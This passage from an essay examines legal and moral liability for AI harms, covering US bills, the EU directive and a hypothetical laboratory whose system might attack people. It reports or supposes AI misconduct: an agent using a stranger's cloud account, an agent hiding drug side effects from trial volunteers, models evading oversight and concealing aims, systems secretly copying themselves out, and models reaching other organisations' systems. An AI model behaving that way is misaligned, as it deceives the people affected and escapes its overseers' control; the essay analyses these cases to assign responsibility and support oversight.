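AB 316 would rule out only that last argument. The developer could still try to show that it had tested the agent properly, that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, or that the supplier was careless with its password. The chain could not blame the agent's autonomy either, because the law also applies to users. If everyone had been careful, the supplier would lose its negligence claim, but it might persuade a court that the chain should not keep the money it had saved.

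Under H 8052, the supplier would probably recover its loss even from a careful developer. A court would presume that the agent knew it had no right to use the account. The break-in was not a capabilities failure, and no standard of care for human IT contractors allows them to use a stranger's account. The developer's best argument might be that "injuries" do not include financial losses, since the bill does not define the word. If the old e-mail had wrongly described the account as the chain's own, the developer could also argue that an honest contractor would have used it.

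If a manager at the chain ignored a warning from the security software that the agent was using an unfamiliar account, and the break-in continued because of her negligence, the developer would no longer be strictly liable for the losses that followed. The supplier could sue the chain, or sue the developer if it had also been negligent. But if the chain were bankrupt and the developer had been careful, the supplier might recover nothing. A fairer rule would let the supplier claim from the developer and let the developer recover a share from the chain. Anat Lior, whom Axios quotes, thinks that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies deploying their models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

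### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive protects victims more in cases with several wrongdoers. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including AI systems, put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

In deciding this, a court must consider how the ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This is nearly the reverse of Matthias's conclusion about machines that learn. Under the directive, the maker of his robot dog could not escape liability merely because the dog had learned to gallop after the sale.

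Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose it if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers would therefore find it hard to use this defence. It may still have another defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. EU countries can limit this second defence, so a developer's liability for a new kind of failure may vary between them.

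When a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the harm, the directive does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The preamble's example is someone exploiting a weakness in a product's security. The manufacturer may be able to recover a share from the third party under national law. Only the fault of the victim, or of someone for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce the compensation. H 8052, by contrast, would release the developer from strict liability if a user's negligence led to the harmful conduct.

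However, the directive would not help the supplier whose cloud account the agent used. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. If the break-in had wiped a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim. The volunteers in the drug trial would have a stronger one if the trial took place in an EU country, because illness counts as injury. They would need to persuade a court that an agent that hides side effects is a defective product and that its letters led to their illness. If they succeeded, the drug company's failure to read the letters would not reduce what the developer had to pay them.

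## What a laboratory that foresees a small chance of catastrophe is liable to

The EU directive entitles people to compensation after a product has injured them, which would be of little use if an AI system killed a million people. Suppose a laboratory plans to train a system that will design new medicines. It estimates a one in 1,000 chance that the system will choose to attack people, and it expects that an attack would kill about a million. Nobody at the laboratory wants an attack.

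In one version of the case, training the system is permissible on the evidence. Outside experts have checked the estimate, the medicines will probably save far more lives than the 1,000 that would be lost on average, and there is no safer way to get them. In the other version, the laboratory is reckless. Its researchers have shown that six more months of work would reduce the chance of catastrophe to one in 10,000, but its executives refuse to wait because a rival might release a system first.

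McMahan's case of the careful driver raises the same question without an intervening agent. The driver takes a small risk with other people's lives for his own purposes, then loses control of his car through bad luck. If taking that risk makes him liable, the laboratory seems to be liable too when its system attacks, unless the system's own choice makes a difference.

The attack is still foreseeable even though the system chose it, because the laboratory had estimated how likely that choice was. But that estimate is harder to trust than one for a mechanical fault, because a system that plans ahead might behave well in tests and wait for a better opportunity. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic has told investors that models have become better at getting around oversight as they have grown more capable, partly by concealing their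 aims.

The choice also changes what would stop the harm. McMahan's driver is in the car, so the explosion that saves the pedestrian also kills the driver. The laboratory's staff are not inside the system, and it could carry on without them.

### Developers' own risk statements

The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, but developers do foresee that their systems might choose to do serious harm. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, and the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April. By August it had raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according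 to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 considers a case close to the laboratory's. It argues that severe misalignment, meaning harmful aims or habits the developer did not intend, is "very unlikely" to run undetected through all of a model's behaviour, but that if it did, safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to limit the resulting catastrophic harm. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The rating has stayed at "low" for a later model, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with that rating but disputes the company's conclusion about how much the model speeds up AI research.

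Anthropic made similar statements when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned in its filing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This is weaker evidence of what the company expects, because companies selling shares commonly list many risks, as an expert on share offerings points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But a company would struggle to call a danger unforeseeable after describing it to investors.

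Some employees put the danger much higher. A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10%. That figure is about AI in general, so it does not contradict a rating of "low" for one company's current models.

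A laboratory also needs good grounds for its estimate if its decision is to be permissible on the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the August report's method but agreed that the risk was low. An estimate can be about right even if the argument for it is poor, but a laboratory that ignored such criticism and carried on would be moving towards the reckless version of the case.

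### Minimal responsibility for an enormous harm

Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, offers a way to limit what minimally responsible people, such as the careful driver, are liable to. The driver's trip was permissible on the evidence and wrong only in the sense that someone who knew what would happen would have stayed at home. The laboratory is in the same position in the version of the case where it acts permissibly.

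McMahan thinks that the driver is liable to be killed if nothing less will save the pedestrian. Bazargan thinks that a person's liability is limited to the harm they threaten multiplied by their degree of responsibility for it. If the driver is 5% responsible for a threatened death, he is liable to no more harm than someone fully responsible for threatening a harm 5% as bad, perhaps a broken wrist. The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure responsibility so precisely. On this view, the pedestrian may still kill the driver if she has to, but only as the lesser evil, and his estate can claim compensation for the harm beyond his liability.

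This limit protects the laboratory much less than the driver. In another of Bazargan's cases, a careful driver is carrying volatile cargo that explodes and threatens 20 people. If she is 5% responsible, she is liable to as much harm as someone fully responsible for one death, so she is liable to be killed. By the same calculation, a laboratory that is 5% responsible for a million threatened deaths is liable to as much harm as someone fully responsible for 50,000. Losing all its money and computers would be a small harm by comparison. So even a careful laboratory could have no claim to compensation if stopping the attack required destroying everything it owned.

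Recklessness therefore makes little difference to how much property the laboratory could lose during an attack, because even a careful laboratory could lose all of it. Recklessness matters more in deciding whether anyone deserves punishment, and what the laboratory may claim if a regulator stops a system that would have been harmless.

Kimberly Ferzan and David Rodin doubt that it is fair to hold people liable when they have done everything morally required of them. Bazargan answers with the case of an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin for bandages. She was right to break in, but she still has to pay for the broken window, because making the owner pay would be even less fair. Similarly, the laboratory could be right to train its system and still owe something to the people its system harms. The case supports liability to compensation more clearly than liability to defensive force,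 since the owner could not justifiably have stopped the walker.

The laboratory might compare itself to an ambulance service, because it is trying to save lives. Unlike McMahan, Bazargan thinks a pedestrian or bystander may not kill a careful ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control, because everyone is better off with ambulances and can be taken to have accepted their risks. Ordinary drivers do not get this protection, partly because public transport could serve the same purpose more safely. The laboratory would have to show that its medicines benefit the people it endangers and that there is no safer way to make them. In the reckless version it could not show this, because waiting six months would have been safer.

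### Whether one in 1,000 is too small

The most serious objection to holding the laboratory liable is that the chance of catastrophe is too small to justify it. Almost everything people do carries some remote danger to others. McMahan mentions that going out in public can spread a fatal flu virus, and it would be absurd to hold people liable for leading normal lives. The system will probably never attack anyone, so the laboratory could also say that it reasonably expected to do no harm.

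One in 1,000 is not a small chance of killing someone. A person who drove to work and back 250 days a year with that chance each way would kill someone every two years on average, and we would call that driver careless. The laboratory's risk is far worse because it has the same chance of killing a million people. Its one decision would kill 1,000 people on average, as many as if 1,000 people each did something certain to kill one person.

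The size of the harm affects both whether the risk is worth worrying about and how much the laboratory is liable to if the attack happens. The driver with the volatile cargo illustrates the second effect. She takes no less care than an ordinary driver and is liable to more only because she threatens more people. Bazargan expects that Ferzan and Rodin might reject that verdict, which depends on adding up harms to different people. But it is hard to believe that someone who endangers a million people should give up no more to protect them than someone who endangers one.

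This reply does not cover every imaginable disaster. A man whose call sets off a bomb that a villain has wired to his phone is not responsible for the explosion, however many people it kills, because he had no reason to think that making a call was risky. A laboratory that trained a program to sort photographs would be in the same position if the program somehow caused a war. The laboratory in this case is in a different position because it has studied the danger and estimated its probability.

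A laboratory that considers its estimate of the chance of catastrophe little better than a guess has reason to be more cautious. If it thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 50, it should act as if the chance were about one in 100, because the average of the two depends almost entirely on the higher figure.

### Before training

Before training, the laboratory's executives are responsible for deciding whether to take the risk. No system exists yet to share that responsibility, and a threat may never arise. McMahan holds that imposing a risk is not enough to make someone liable to defensive harm. If two equally careful drivers are on the road and one car goes out of control, only the driver of that car is liable. On this view, the laboratory is not liable to defensive harm in the 999 cases out of 1,000 in which its system would never attack.

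A government can still stop the laboratory, just as it can require a driving licence without proving that the applicant would crash. Stopping the threat at this stage also places little burden on the laboratory, which only has to wait or not train the system at all. If a regulator halts the project in the reckless version, the laboratory has little ground for complaint, since it had no right to take that risk. The case for compensating it for the delay is stronger in the permissible version, as a government might compensate a farmer whose healthy animals it slaughters to contain a disease.

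In both versions, the laboratory could also fairly be expected to give outside experts access to its system and training records, and to pay for their work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how limited such access can be. The reviewers, working for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. People who may die in an attack have a strong claim to an independent check of the estimate, and the company should not be able to suppress a result it dislikes.

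The laboratory might say that halting is pointless because a rival would train a similar system. That is sometimes true, and it could explain why companies are reluctant to promise to stop. Thezvi reports, among Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, that its safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. But the threat of a rival is a reason for a government to halt every laboratory taking the same risk. It also does little to defend the reckless executives, because a rival's willingness to endanger people is a poor excuse for endangering them first.

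### After release

After release, the system may be working in hospitals and research centres without having harmed anyone. The laboratory is still responsible for watching it, and customers become responsible for the access they give it. Withdrawing it would now do more harm, because patients may depend on it.

What the laboratory learns at this stage can change whether it is acting permissibly. Suppose a system that was going to attack would have an even chance of first trying to copy itself secretly to an outside computer, while a harmless system would have a one in 1,000 chance of doing this by mistake. If the laboratory catches its system making such a copy, the chance of an attack rises from one in 1,000 to about one in three:

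$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.33$$

A laboratory that was careful when it released the system would be reckless to leave it running after that. It should pay to withdraw the system and help hospitals manage without it. If the laboratory refused, a regulator could take control of the servers without wronging it.

The laboratory can only react to signs it sees. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says in its filing that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour. The same article reports that four models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. After this warning, Anthropic suspended some evaluations and some of its riskier training environments.

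In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that developers pay for the larger risk they took. After a catastrophe, the laboratory may be bankrupt, or there may be no courts left to award compensation. Weil gives the example of the drug trial in which an AI system deceives volunteers, and treats it as a warning that a more cunning system might have waited and done something far worse.

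Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common enough. Suppose that a court values a million lives at $10 trillion and that no developer or insurer could pay more than $20 billion for one accident. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, developers could pay up to $20 trillion over time, which would cover the risk. If there are only ten, they could pay at most $200 billion. Weil admits that punitive damages would be too weak in that case and suggests that governments might have to approve systems before release. A government could also charge for the risk itself. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion harm, the charge would be $10 billion. If it were due before training, a laboratory would have a strong reason to spend the extra six months making its system safer.

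### During an attack

Once the system attacks, it poses an unjust threat, which meets McMahan's causal condition. In both versions, the laboratory is responsible for that threat because it knowingly took the risk. The system might also be responsible if it is a moral agent, but people would have to shut it down either way.

Disconnecting the machines the system runs on, cancelling its passwords or blocking its messages might stop the attack. The laboratory should provide whatever would help, including the system's records and the engineers who understand it best. It has no right to withhold trade secrets while people are dying. If the only way to stop the attack is to erase the system, the laboratory has no claim to compensation, even though the system may be worth billions of dollars.

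The laboratory should also pay for containment. Suppose the system has copied itself to a university's computers, and the authorities have to destroy those computers. The university did nothing wrong, so it can claim compensation, and it is fairer for the laboratory to pay than for taxpayers to. The laboratory should likewise compensate a hospital that loses a service it relied on. Wide proportionality still limits what the authorities may do if shutting down the hospital's computers would endanger patients.

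The necessity requirement also protects the laboratory. If disconnecting one data centre would end the attack, the authorities may not destroy the others as a warning to the industry. A court can decide on punishment later.

### Executives, researchers and support staff

The people who work at the laboratory are not all equally responsible for its decision. In Bazargan's example of 20 people who conspire to push a boulder onto someone, each is responsible for the whole killing because they share a plan. The laboratory's staff share a plan to make medicines, but sharing that plan does not make each of them responsible for everything the system does.

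The executives are most responsible, because they know about the risk and can stop the project. In the reckless version, those who voted against a six-month delay share responsibility for that decision. They could fairly be removed from their jobs and made to return their bonuses, and a court might convict them of a crime. An executive who argued for the delay and lost the vote is much less responsible, although she might have done more by warning a regulator.

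Researchers often know more than executives but control less. A researcher who measures the risk and reports it honestly helps executives make a better-informed decision. One who changes the results to please managers could be more to blame than an executive who trusts those results. A safety researcher who stays may make an attack less likely, so resigning is not always the better choice. But that doesn't excuse someone who stays only to make the system more powerful.

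Cleaners and cooks have almost no control over the system, and the laboratory could replace them within a week. Assigning them a tiny share of responsibility would not protect them enough because, by Bazargan's calculation, even a one in a million share of responsibility for a million deaths would equal full responsibility for one death. It is much more plausible that their contribution falls below the minimum for any liability. Bazargan also suggests that when many small contributions combine and none is needed for the harm, each person is responsible for no more than their own contribution.

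Knowledge of the danger no longer separates these groups as clearly as it might have. Any receptionist can read in a newspaper that her employer considers its technology a possible danger to humanity, but she can't delay the training or switch off the system, so the groups differ mainly in how much control they have. Shareholders can read the same warnings before they invest. It seems fair that they should lose money if a regulator withdraws the system, since they bought a share of its profits knowing about the danger, but they chose to risk only a limited financial loss.

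### Why responsibility does not justify violence

This argument does not support private violence against anyone who works on AI, from cleaners to chief executives. Being responsible for a danger is only one condition for liability to defensive force, and the others are not met.

Once an AI system is attacking, harming the laboratory's staff would rarely stop it and could easily make things worse by injuring the people who know how to shut it down. Someone who attacked an engineer on the way to work would not know that doing so would save anyone, or that nothing else would, though philosophers' examples often stipulate that both are certain.

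Before an attack, the threat is uncertain, and as Frowe argued, that uncertainty limits what others may do even to a person responsible for the threat. In the laboratory's case, the chance that the system would never attack anyone is 999 in 1,000. If it never would, then on McMahan's view the laboratory's staff are not liable to defensive harm at all. Violence would not reliably prevent the danger either, since the company could hire other people or a rival could train the same system.

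Halting the work through public authority is much less harmful and more likely to succeed. A court or regulator can examine the evidence, hear the laboratory's reply and order every developer to stop, and it can correct a mistake by letting the work resume. Rodin, as Bazargan reports, similarly argues for leaving most disputes to later redress, because people defending themselves usually have a stake in the outcome, little time to think and incomplete information. He makes an exception for harms that no compensation can repair, such as death. For a catastrophe, that exception gives governments a reason to act before training, while they have time to examine the evidence, but it does not entitle someone who has read an alarming risk report to act in their place. Voters, journalists and the laboratory's own staff can press a slow government to act, and a researcher who takes evidence of a concealed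 danger to a regulator may do more to stop it than anyone outside the company could.
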